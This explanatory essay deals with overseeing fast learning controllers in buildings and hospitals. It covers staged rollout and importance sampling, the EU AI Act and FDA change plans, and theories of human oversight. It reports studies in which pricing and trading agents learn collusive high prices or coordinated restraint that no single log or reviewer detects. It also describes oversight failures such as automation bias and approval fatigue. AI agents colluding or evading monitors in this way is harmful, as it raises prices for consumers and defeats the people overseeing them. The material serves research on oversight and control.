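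| Test it offline | Engineers run it on stored situations, including the manager's list of critical ones, and estimate its reward from the logs | The effects of actions that the old policy never took |
| Run it in shadow | For two weeks it receives live readings, and a program records its settings without sending them | How the rooms would respond to its settings |
| Release it in stages | It controls 3 zones for two weeks, then 15 zones for 20 days, then all 60 | Trouble that starts only when all 60 zones share the chiller |
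| Keep the old version ready | The operator can restore the previous policy at once | Changes to the building since engineers trained the old version |

The shadow run can mislead engineers because the candidate observes each room as the old policy left it. A candidate that would have preheated a room at five may observe a cold room at eight and propose heavy heating that it would not have needed if it had been in control. Engineers therefore learn more from its response to each observation than from the sum of its proposals over a morning.

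In the first stage, the candidate controls three zones for a total of 42 zone-days. Even if none of them has a fault, the fault rate could still be as high as about 7%, so these zones should be ordinary offices. The second stage adds 300 zone-days. If those are also free of faults, and each zone-day counts as separate evidence, the upper bound falls to about 1%. The engineers should also write down beforehand which results will make them restore the old policy, because after months of work on a candidate they will be inclined to extend its trial.

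The old version is useful only if it still works. If the engineers replaced the occupancy sensors during the update, the old network may respond wrongly to the new signals, and the operator would have to use the thermostats instead.

Shadow running and the two trial stages take 48 days, so the owner could manage about seven updates a year. A tenant who moves in the day after an update would have a long wait for the next one, but engineers can adjust that tenant's temperature limits by hand until then.

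### Estimating a policy from another policy's log

The offline test has to estimate how the candidate would have performed last winter, but the log shows only what followed from the old policy's choices. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the logged decisions, a method called importance sampling. Decisions that the candidate would make more often than the old policy count for more, and the others count for less:

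weight = probability under the candidate ÷ probability under the old policy

Suppose the old policy set a room to 20 or 21 degrees with equal probability. The average reward was −€1.00 at 20 degrees and −€0.60 at 21. The candidate chooses 21 degrees 80% of the time, so those decisions get a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and the others get 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The estimated reward is:

½ × 1.6 × (−0.60) + ½ × 0.4 × (−1.00) = −€0.68

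The old policy averaged −€0.80, so the candidate looks better, and nobody has had to let it control a radiator.

This works only if the old policy sometimes took the actions the candidate would take, and if the log recorded the probability of each action the old policy took. If a policy always picks its highest-scoring setting, its log contains no evidence about the others. Engineers can make it occasionally pick another permitted setting, though this uses slightly more energy or slightly reduces comfort.

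Linked decisions are much harder to reweight. To judge a whole hour, engineers have to multiply the weights of its steps:

weight of a run = w₁ × w₂ × w₃ × … × wₙ

With one decision a minute, an hour has 60 steps. A logged hour with 30 settings of each kind gets a weight of about 1.5 millionths, while an hour set to 21 degrees throughout would get nearly 1.8 trillion. The average weight over all possible hours is 1, but the estimate depends almost entirely on a few very rare hours.

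The average squared weight shows how fast the evidence disappears. Here it is ½ × 1.6² + ½ × 0.4² = 1.36 per step, and the number of logged runs that still carry useful information is roughly:

useful runs = logged runs ÷ 1.36ⁿ

| Steps in each run | Useful runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 735 |
| 10 | 46 |
| 20 | 2 |
| 60 | Far fewer than 1 |

The building's control system chooses 60 settings every minute, so if engineers reweight all the zones together, a single minute has the same problem as a 60-step run.

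The method works much better for small changes. If the candidate chooses 21 degrees 52% of the time instead of 50%, the average squared weight is only 1.0016, and 1,000 logged days of 1,440 steps each still contain about 100 useful ones. But many small changes can add up to a large one, so engineers should also compare each candidate with the last version that people reviewed thoroughly. For larger changes, they can cap the biggest weights or fill the gaps with a simulation. Both make the estimate steadier but can bias it.

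### Changes planned in advance

Retraining a controller on its own logs can create a feedback loop. Suppose the agent lets the reading room go cold and people stop using it. The sensors then correctly record an empty room, and the next version learns from a year of data that the room doesn't need heating. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take suitable measures against such loops. The Act doesn't specify the measures, but engineers could, for example, heat the reading room on randomly chosen afternoons and see whether people come back.

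Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider had determined them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider might describe retraining every two months with the same reward formula, sensors and temperature limits. A new reward formula would fall outside that description.

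The exemption works only if the description is specific enough to test. "The controller will adapt to the building" isn't, because it would cover almost anything. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) identify the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a particular difficulty for AI agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on behaviour that changes during use.

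The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan for a device. In guidance for AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks that the plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

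The protocol is the most useful part to copy. For the building, it would contain the five steps in the table above, with a pass mark for each. Since nobody can read the networks themselves, the regulator or owner would approve a readable procedure for changing the policy instead of approving each new network. A candidate could still pass every test and cause harm that the tests didn't measure.

### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

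All these tests examine one agent at a time, but some harms arise only when agents interact. The best-known evidence comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers of competing products, each with its own Q-learning agent. In every period, both agents simultaneously picked one of 15 prices, and each received its own profit as its reward. They saw the two prices from the previous period but could not communicate. Each agent's table had 3,375 entries, one for each price it could pick after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The agents tried prices at random at first, then did so less and less. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set-up. A session normally ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

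They measured the result on a scale from competition to monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what the sellers earn when neither could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. The agents' profit gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. Agents with no memory of past prices priced almost competitively.

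Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this response as punishment. Economists don't consider high prices alone to be collusion; sellers must also deter one another from undercutting.

A recent audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), confirms the high prices but disputes this explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same simulated market. The average price was about 1.78, roughly 20% above the competitive price of 1.47. Forcing one seller to cut its price set off the same response as before. But in 960 pairs, so did forcing it to raise its price, which gives the other seller nothing to punish.

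They also calculated the best long-run plan for undercutting each frozen partner and found that it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had estimated that their agents gave up at most about 1%, but that figure measures the loss from one poor price at a time. If the audit is right, prices stayed high because the agents never discovered that undercutting would be more profitable.

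### Traders that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied the same question in a simulated financial market. In each period, two Q-learning agents receive an asset's end-of-period value and choose how much to trade. A large order moves the price against both agents, so they earn more together if both trade less. A market maker sets the price but cannot tell who sent which order, because other traders' random orders (noise) are mixed in. Each agent's only inputs are the previous price and the asset's previous and current values.

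With little noise, the agents reached about 0.75 on the scale from competition to a perfect cartel, and earned about 10% more than competing traders would. They could not have earned much more. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) calculates that in a similar model, a perfect cartel of two traders earns only 12.5% more than competing traders.

Dou and colleagues found two different causes. With little noise, an unusually large price movement led both agents to trade aggressively for about two periods before they held back again. When the researchers removed the last price from the agents' inputs, the extra profit fell to zero.

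When there was a lot of noise, the agents didn't react to one another. If an aggressive order coincided with bad luck and lost a lot, the agent lowered its estimate of that action's value and rarely tried it again. If an aggressive order happened to do well, the agent repeated it until the estimate became realistic. Both agents therefore became too cautious, and both profited from it. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". An overseer who searched the logs for threats or retaliation would find none, even though the market had become less liquid and its prices less informative.

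### Learning time and realism

The strongest doubt about these simulations is over how long the agents take to settle. Calvano and colleagues' agents needed 850,000 periods on average at the midpoint of the range of settings, which would take 97 years if sellers changed prices once an hour. Dou and colleagues' trading agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which would take between about six hours and 19 months at 1,000 periods a second.

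Both teams point out that firms can train agents in simulation before using them. Dou and colleagues say that hedge funds often do this with trading agents. But coordination learned with one partner may not work with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents that had not trained together, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, and the price rise above the competitive level shrank by 80%. So two firms that train their agents separately may not have high prices at first, but prices can rise later if the agents keep learning. In the 2020 experiment, the new pairs recovered much of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

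The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones, which have more sellers, changing costs and a mixture of programs. When Calvano and colleagues let another seller enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%.

Some evidence from real markets agrees with the simulations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, whose margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors also adopted pricing software. The increase took a couple of years. Margins did not change significantly at stations that adopted the software alone. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so these programs may not have used reinforcement learning. They wouldn't have needed it to raise prices, since *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing systems can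 do so without any learned threats.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how it can exist without agreement or intent. This is reasonable as a point about language or law, and Dou and colleagues themselves say that such behaviour falls outside current antitrust enforcement, which looks for communication or shared intent. But the behaviour has the same effect on price and liquidity whatever it is called.

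### What happens with deep networks

Agents that learn with tables are a poor guide to how deep reinforcement learning agents behave, and the evidence on whether deep agents collude is mixed. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), deep agents always colluded when sellers had limited capacity, but only sometimes in a market like Calvano's. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that two common deep methods generally ended closer to the competitive price than table-based methods did. High prices were even less likely when the two deep methods competed against each other.

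Frick's deep agents give more cause for concern. They could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly price changes. That is still a long time for a market to stay the same, but it is much less than 97 years. In 36% of cases, the partner's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, the cut would have been profitable, but typically by only hundredths of a percent.

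Deep trading agents have produced the most consistent results. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Fast selling lowers the price for both, and competing traders sell too much at the start. All ten trained pairs held back at first and got better prices than competing traders would have. In every run, when the researchers forced one agent to make a larger first sale, the other sped up its own sales, and the first agent lost more than it had gained. The researchers tested only this kind of deviation, in a market with almost no random price movement, so the result is weaker evidence of deterrence than testing every deviation would be.

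Agents' memory seems to affect whether they do better than the competitive result. The same two researchers' earlier paper, *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), found that deep agents stayed close to that result when they saw only the current state. Better-than-competitive results became much more frequent once the agents could also see recent prices and their own past trades. A designer might therefore limit what agents remember, though they would then trade less well. Limiting memory might not help in a noisy market, because the excessive caution that Dou and colleagues found there doesn't depend on remembering the other agent's behaviour.

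### Harm that no single log shows

Neither a price of 1.78 nor a small order looks unusual on its own. The limits on order size and position that trading firms must set would not stop agents that hold back, because those agents trade less than competing ones would. Reviewers at one firm could check every decision and see only a program that earns good profits within its limits. Detecting the harm requires comparing prices with costs across the whole market.

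A competition authority could do this, but it can't calculate the profit gain directly, because nobody knows the competitive price in a real market. It can look for margins that rise after several sellers adopt similar software, as the petrol study did, although that may take years. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain suspect programs and test them in a simulated copy of the industry. The experiments with strangers show that the authority would have to test the sellers' programs together, because each frozen program might price almost competitively against a partner it had never met.

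Electricity networks face similar risks. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) found that simulated bidding agents sometimes learned to sustain better-than-competitive results without being told to collude. Agents can also cause trouble without gaining from it. Suppose 200 buildings in one district use the same learned controller, and electricity becomes cheap at five in the morning. Each building starts preheating and draws an extra 50 kilowatts, well within its own limit. Together they draw an extra 10 megawatts, but the local grid has only 8 to spare.

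All 200 managers would see sensible preheating in their logs, and only the grid operator can see the total load. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the underlying problem in financial markets, where safeguards that work when traders make independent errors may fail when the traders share a model or similar training data. In the district, if each building preheats for half an hour and the operator can spread the starts evenly over two hours, only about 50 buildings draw the extra power at once, for a total of 2.5 megawatts. Raising the five o'clock price might only move the problem, because 200 agents that keep learning could all discover that power is now cheaper at four. The operator therefore has to measure the total load after every change and needs authority to limit it directly.

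## Whether these measures count as human oversight

A grid operator who caps the load of 200 buildings restrains their controllers, but this may not count as human oversight. In Europe, whether it does depends first on Article 14 of the AI Act. Researchers also disagree about what oversight is, and some would exclude measures that others consider the best form of oversight for a fast agent.

### Article 14 for a fast agent

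The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording in force since 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The more plausible reading is that oversight must continue for as long as the system is in service, though the phrase could also mean that someone must be able to follow every decision as the agent makes it. A period of use lasts months or years, so an engineer who reviews the previous day's charts each morning does so while the system is in use.

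Paragraph 5 supports the looser reading. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not require people to confirm each result from other high-risk systems.

Operating limits fit paragraph 1 less well. People choose them before the system is in use, and a program enforces them during use. A controller that nobody monitored would probably not comply, even if its limits were excellent.

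Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A shield can therefore reduce the risk first and leave the rest to the overseers, whether or not the shield itself counts as oversight. Paragraph 2 does not list wasted energy as a risk.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This is difficult to achieve for fast agents, because more autonomy calls for stronger oversight but gives a person less opportunity to intervene in individual actions. The provider has to compensate with other measures, such as earlier alarms, an automatic handover to the thermostats or more frequent reviews.

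Paragraph 4 lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares them with the measures available in the building.

| Overseers must be able to | Measures in the building | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Alarms, summaries of critical situations, daily charts for each zone | Faults that look normal in the data, such as the cold reading room, and knowledge that lapses when the policy changes |
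| Stay aware of automation bias | Training and planted faults | Operators learn to trust a screen without alarms |
| Interpret the output correctly | Splitting the reward into parts, running a decision again with changed readings | A single setting makes little sense apart from the plan it belongs to |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Locking a zone, returning a wing to thermostats | A review comes too late to reverse a setting |
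| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A switch to the thermostats | Harm that builds up within seconds |

The power to stop the system is the easiest to provide, as long as the thermostats work. Understanding the system is the hardest, because the owner can't buy any equipment that makes the network readable. The paragraph also covers only what the provider supplies. Even a perfect stop switch doesn't help at night if nobody is on duty to use it, which is why Article 26 separately requires the owner to assign competent people to oversight.

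AESIA's non-binding guide recommends much stricter oversight. In high-risk uses, AESIA usually wants a person to validate every action, even when there are many. It advises against relying on intervention afterwards, because harm to people's rights can be hard to undo. This makes sense for AESIA's example of an insulin pump, where a doctor checks each proposed dose. In the 60-zone building, reviewers would have to spend a combined 240 hours a day checking actions, and they would soon stop paying attention. Since Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, AESIA's advice seems poorly suited to fast agents.

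### Which agents it covers, and from when

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists several kinds, including safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could put people's lives and health at risk. Theatre ventilation would probably qualify, but office heating probably wouldn't, and AI-based trading doesn't at present. Article 14 is therefore a voluntary benchmark for many fast agents.

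Article 14 and the Act's logging duties both start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The law firm Cooley explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements mainly because the technical standards were late.

The exemption for existing systems applies by type and model, so it is broader than it may seem. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a controller before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design stays materially unchanged. It is unclear how that condition applies to a learned controller. The manufacturer could replace the whole network every two months and argue that the design was still the same.

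The standard is also unfinished. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. The expected standard for human oversight was prEN 18229-1, which AESIA's guide still describes as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. But the European Committee for Standardization's *prEN 18229-1* page now gives its title as "Logging". The draft entered its enquiry, the stage for comments and a vote, on 28 May 2026.

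Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted comments until 7 October. The final version could follow quickly because, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the standards bodies have agreed that drafts may skip the final formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive.

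The table of contents of prEN 18229-3 lists clauses on reaction time, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which is encouraging for anyone who has to oversee a fast agent. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. Operating limits are not a separate category, although the 2020 White Paper listed them as a form of oversight.

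### Limits as oversight, or as control

A good argument supports the White Paper's position. When a manager sets a minimum of 18 °C for the reading room, that judgement governs every setting the controller sends there. A reviewer who spends ten seconds approving each setting has less influence, because the reviewer gets tired. If the purpose of oversight is for human judgement to prevail over the machine's, a well-chosen limit achieves this far more often than a reviewer does.

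However, a limit can't reveal that it has become wrong, as when someone fills a storeroom with servers.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* therefore separates control from oversight, and calls the two together "supervision". Control prevents failures through technical or operational measures that act before or during use. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of management and governance. It is used to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to prevent the next one. By these definitions, the building's limits, shield and stop switch are control, while the daily review of charts is oversight. An alarm that calls an engineer is also oversight, but it prevents harm only if the engineer also has a means of control.

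Distinguishing limits from reviews keeps an owner from mistaking one for the other. An owner with 83 carefully written limits may believe that the building is under oversight when nobody has looked at a chart since spring. Even with thorough monthly reviews, an owner may have no way to stop a pipe from freezing overnight.

According to the paper, after-the-fact oversight can be enough when people can easily repair errors, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. The office building comes close to meeting this condition, since a chilly afternoon does little lasting harm. But the owner has to show explicitly that the condition holds for each risk, and reconsider when the use changes. In the paper's example, a self-driving car's safety depends on a passenger who can take over, but the car is then used to carry children. Similarly, an alarm plan that depends on a night operator no longer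 works if the owner stops staffing the night shift.

Part of this dispute is only about words. Gaube and colleagues count halting a single output in real time as oversight, so a stop switch is oversight in their framework but control in the other. The dispute is also practical. A constraint qualifies by itself on the White Paper's list, whereas Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity of people who monitor and intervene, so a limit that nobody revisits counts as oversight only on the White Paper's list.

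### Where a person enters the causal chain

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to settle such questions by looking at cause and effect. They distinguish two roles that a person can have in a decision:

- gate: the process can't produce a decision without the person's contribution
- switch: the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override them

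They call someone in the gate role a human in the loop and someone in the switch role a human on the loop. The ten reviewers who approve the building's settings act as gates. If the controller instead displayed each setting for thirty seconds and then sent it unless someone objected, the reviewers would see the same numbers but act as switches. If all ten fell asleep, the controller would keep sending new settings to the heating, whereas under the approval rule it would send none.

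On this account, the person in the switch role provides the human oversight. A person whose approval the process needs is part of the process, and may approve everything without thinking. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person with a working switch may protect people better than a formal approver does. The experiments on approval fatigue support their argument, which is nearly the opposite of AESIA's recommendation.

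A person on the loop can act at different times. An operator might intervene live, or an engineer might review the logs weekly and adjust the system's future behaviour. Baum and Laux also include people who set boundaries before the system runs, and call this anticipatory involvement. Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver has no time to intervene, but may be able to adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand.

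A limit counts as human oversight only if it is aimed at a live process in a particular setting and people can inspect how it works and revise it. The reading room's 18 °C minimum counts if the manager chose it for this building, checks the results and can change it. A limit that the manufacturer permanently fixed at the factory is ordinary design. This test seems better than counting all limits as oversight or counting none, because it takes account of the storeroom full of servers.

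Even then, the manager may not count as an overseer. Baum and Laux use that word only for someone who is systematically prepared, can consciously monitor the system and intervene, and thereby substantially reduces the risks from AI. A manager who sets the minimum and returns a year later wouldn't meet this test. Baum and Laux don't say how much reduction is substantial, and acknowledge that the threshold is difficult to set.

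They also point out a risk for experienced overseers. In one of their examples, an intensive care doctor has worked with a warning system for so long that its criteria for danger have shaped the doctor's own judgment. The doctor can still override the system but is less able to notice what it misses. Similarly, a building engineer who learned what a normal winter looks like from the agent's charts might accept an empty, cold reading room as normal.

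One remedy is to add someone independent of daily operations. Gaube and colleagues describe a compliance layer in which a hospital's compliance officer might order that a model be retrained in response to patients' reports. In the building, a person outside the engineering team could collect complaints and have the authority to demand changes.

### Human reasons and responsible people

Philosophers have approached the same problem through the idea of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people concerned and to the relevant facts. It meets the tracing condition if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted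 responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to intervene in real time, so speed alone doesn't rule out meaningful control.

The heating agent in the reading room fails on tracking. People sitting in the cold are a good reason to turn up the heating, but the agent can't respond to them because its sensors miss them. An operator on duty wouldn't change this if the operator's screen also showed the room as empty. Engineers can check for tracking by changing a logged reading and running the network again, but they can only test the reasons they think of.

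Tracing depends on what people understood when they made their choices. If a manager signed off the weight of €0.50 without realising that it would leave the draughty entrance hall cold, the signature leads back to a person who did not understand the consequence. The signature would do much more to establish tracing if an engineer had first shown the manager a simulated January day in the hall.

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for the person who does the overseeing:

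- causal power, meaning that the person can change something relevant
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation and the possible remedies
- self-control, meaning that the person can choose an action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk

In their view, the first three together make someone morally responsible. An organisation can easily spread these conditions over several people, as in the building. The engineer who wrote the reward formula understands it but is asleep at five in the morning. The night operator has the switch but doesn't know why the east wing is heating up. If a pipe bursts, the owner may blame the operator, who had a duty to prevent it but didn't know how. Gaube and colleagues warn about this sort of oversight, which gives people responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. Tracing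 should lead to the engineer or the owner here, and a record of who approved what makes that easier.

### Evidence first, or no deployment

Green (2022) doubts whether the arrangements described as human oversight work at all. As Sterz and colleagues report, Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and criticised them for relying on abilities that people have not been shown to have. Worse, a nominal overseer can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green therefore wants institutions to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, instead of adding a person and assuming that the person will catch the errors.

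This would reverse the usual order for the building, because the owner would have to show before the first winter that the night staff can find faults in recorded or simulated data, and that the controller is worth having at the detection rate they achieve. If the staff missed as much as Anthropic's testers did, the owner would have to rely on limits on the controller.

Sterz and colleagues consider the overall evidence mixed, since operators in some studies did find automated systems' errors. This weakens the claim that human oversight generally fails, but if results vary this much between settings, a system's owner has even more reason to measure how well oversight works in their own.

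The AI Now Institute, then at New York University, went further in its reply to the White Paper. In *Submission to the European Commission on “White Paper on AI”*, Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020) argue that regulators should entirely restrict the use of a system, especially in sensitive social domains, if people can't oversee it meaningfully, whether for technical reasons or because they lack the knowledge or capacity. They recommend an impact assessment before anyone commits to deploying the system. Otherwise, the assessment can only change details of a decision already made.

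Kak and colleagues mainly discuss welfare benefits and criminal justice, so their argument applies less directly to heating. But their proposal to include the people whom a system directly affects in its oversight suits the building very well. The readers know that they are cold, regardless of what the occupancy sensors report. A button on the wall marked "too cold" would probably expose the fault within a day, even though the agent's value estimates, the alarms and the zone charts had not revealed it.

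If the agent is banned, something else has to run the building, and ordinary thermostats also leave rooms cold. An owner should therefore compare the agent with the system it would replace. The agent could easily be the better choice for offices, where the thermostats can take over at any time, but it might not be where a single failure could kill someone.

A more optimistic view is that engineers can gradually check less as regular reviews turn up fewer surprises. This is reasonable if the evidence supports it. After a year in which no faults were found, the building's reviewer might check fewer zone charts a day, though lasting faults would then be found later. Close review would resume when the policy was retrained. But people also relax without good evidence, because they trust a system more with each month that passes without visible problems, even if it has faults nobody has noticed.

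### A hospital's power supply

The disagreements matter more when the stakes are higher. Suppose a learned controller manages a hospital's electricity. On ordinary days, it charges a battery when power is cheap and shifts the laundry, chillers and car chargers to hours when demand is lower. During a power cut, it also decides which circuits stay on.

The hospital needs 1,200 kilowatts, of which 300 go to operating theatres, intensive care and other critical circuits. In a power cut, the backup supply can deliver only 1,000 kilowatts, so the controller has to disconnect 200 kilowatts of load within half a second or the backup may fail as well. A person could just about press a button in that time, but could not work out which circuits to disconnect.

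| View | Office building | Hospital during a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Limits are a form of oversight | The temperature limits qualify | A rule that protects critical circuits qualifies |
| Limits are control, and oversight is review and governance | Limits plus regular review are enough, because errors are cheap to repair | Control has to prevent the harm by itself, and review can only help next time |
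| The person's causal role decides | A prepared manager who reviews and revises the limits can be an overseer | The same is possible between power cuts, but nobody oversees the half second itself |
| The system must track reasons and its acts must trace to a person | Fails in the reading room until the owner corrects it | Possible without live intervention, if the choice of circuits follows medical need and a responsible person understood it |
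| Institutions must justify use beforehand | A measured detection rate and a working fallback could suffice | Needs evidence about power cuts, which are rare |
| No meaningful oversight, no deployment | Use is defensible if occupants can object and the thermostats can take over | The agent should not make this choice |
| Oversight can relax with experience | Possible within a year or so | Not within a working lifetime |

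The views differ on the half second in which nobody can act. Some allow a machine to decide alone if people prepared the decision well, while others treat the absence of a person as a reason not to use the agent. Speed can't be the whole objection, because hospitals already use automatic switches to bring in backup power, and nobody suggests that an electrician should approve each transfer.

Engineers can specify and test the conventional switch's behaviour completely. A fixed list might disconnect the laundry first, then the car chargers, then the kitchens, and never the operating theatres. Twelve non-essential circuits have 4,096 combinations of on and off, and a computer can check the list against all of them. The switch therefore comes close to meeting the condition that *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* sets for control without human oversight, while a neural network that responds to hundreds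 of readings is far from meeting it.

Power cuts are too rare for experience alone to show how reliably the agent handles them. At two a year, the hospital would have 20 in ten years. Even if the agent handled all of them well, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% per power cut. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 power cuts without a failure, or 150 years. Monthly drills would shorten this to 25 years. Simulations could supply thousands of cases overnight, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulation.

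The sensible solution is to use the fixed list during power cuts and have the agent manage the flexible equipment on ordinary days, when a mistake costs money or delays the laundry. This arrangement could fit most of the views, including a cautious version of AI Now's, because the agent no longer makes the choice that nobody can oversee.

The division is incomplete, though, because both parts use the same battery. An agent that sells stored power at six in the evening could leave the battery empty when the grid fails at seven. If the generators don't start, the critical circuits need 300 kilowatt-hours to run for an hour. The hospital therefore has to stop the agent from draining the battery below that level, and enforce the limit outside the agent's software. If the battery holds 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the agent could then trade 700.

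### Testing for compliance

Whichever view the law follows, someone has to check whether an arrangement meets it. Langer and colleagues describe methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments with real overseers. A checklist might take its items almost directly from Article 14: the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. An auditor could tick all three for the building in an afternoon without learning whether the night operator would notice a fault.

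Experiments can measure whether oversight reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways it can do so, each more demanding than the last, and a system's owner could test all three.

The least demanding form of human oversight is handover, in which people take over when the system fails. The yearly switch to the thermostats on a cold morning would test this if the owner also timed how long the staff took.

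Error detection takes more work. Suppose the owner plants 20 faults and the operators find 16. That is a detection rate of 80%, but with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Detecting a fault is also only the beginning. If operators choose the right response to 90% of the faults they find, and carry it out in time in 90% of those cases, they prevent harm in:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 65% of cases

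AESIA also recommends planting deliberate errors, but only in test environments, because doing so in a working system could cause a real error. This is sound advice for an insulin pump. In the building, engineers could play recorded faults on the operators' screens and block their commands from reaching the radiators. Operators who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention than usual, so the test is likely to overstate how well they normally notice faults.

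The most demanding standard is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone. An overseer can fall short of it by intervening too often. Suppose an operator steps in 20 times in a month, 8 times correctly and 12 times needlessly. If each correct intervention prevents €60 of discomfort and each needless one wastes €5 by cancelling useful preheating, the operator saves €480 and wastes €60. With only one correct intervention and the same 12 needless ones, the net gain would be zero, before wages. A test that counts only detected faults would not measure the losses from needless interventions.

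Langer and colleagues ask how often to repeat such tests, for example after each system update or change of staff. The building's system has up to seven updates a year. It would be reasonable to test the policy after every update, and to test the operators whenever the staff, the screens or the kinds of fault change.

Some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed measure. If the north side of the building is harder to heat, the owner can give all tenants the same temperature or spend the same amount on each, but not both. Either could count as fair, and no experiment can show which one the overseer should defend.

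Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as human oversight, because its owner can always justify it in hindsight. The owner should therefore commit to a justification beforehand. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* provides a form for this, with entries for each method's timing, the risks it addresses, the people involved, the conditions it depends on, how it can fail and how it will be reviewed. For the daily zone charts, the risk would be long periods of cold in occupied rooms, and the method would depend on a reviewer who knows how people use each room. The owner would have to list as a possible failure that the sensors may show a full room as empty. An inspector could then ask when someone last counted the people in the reading room in person.
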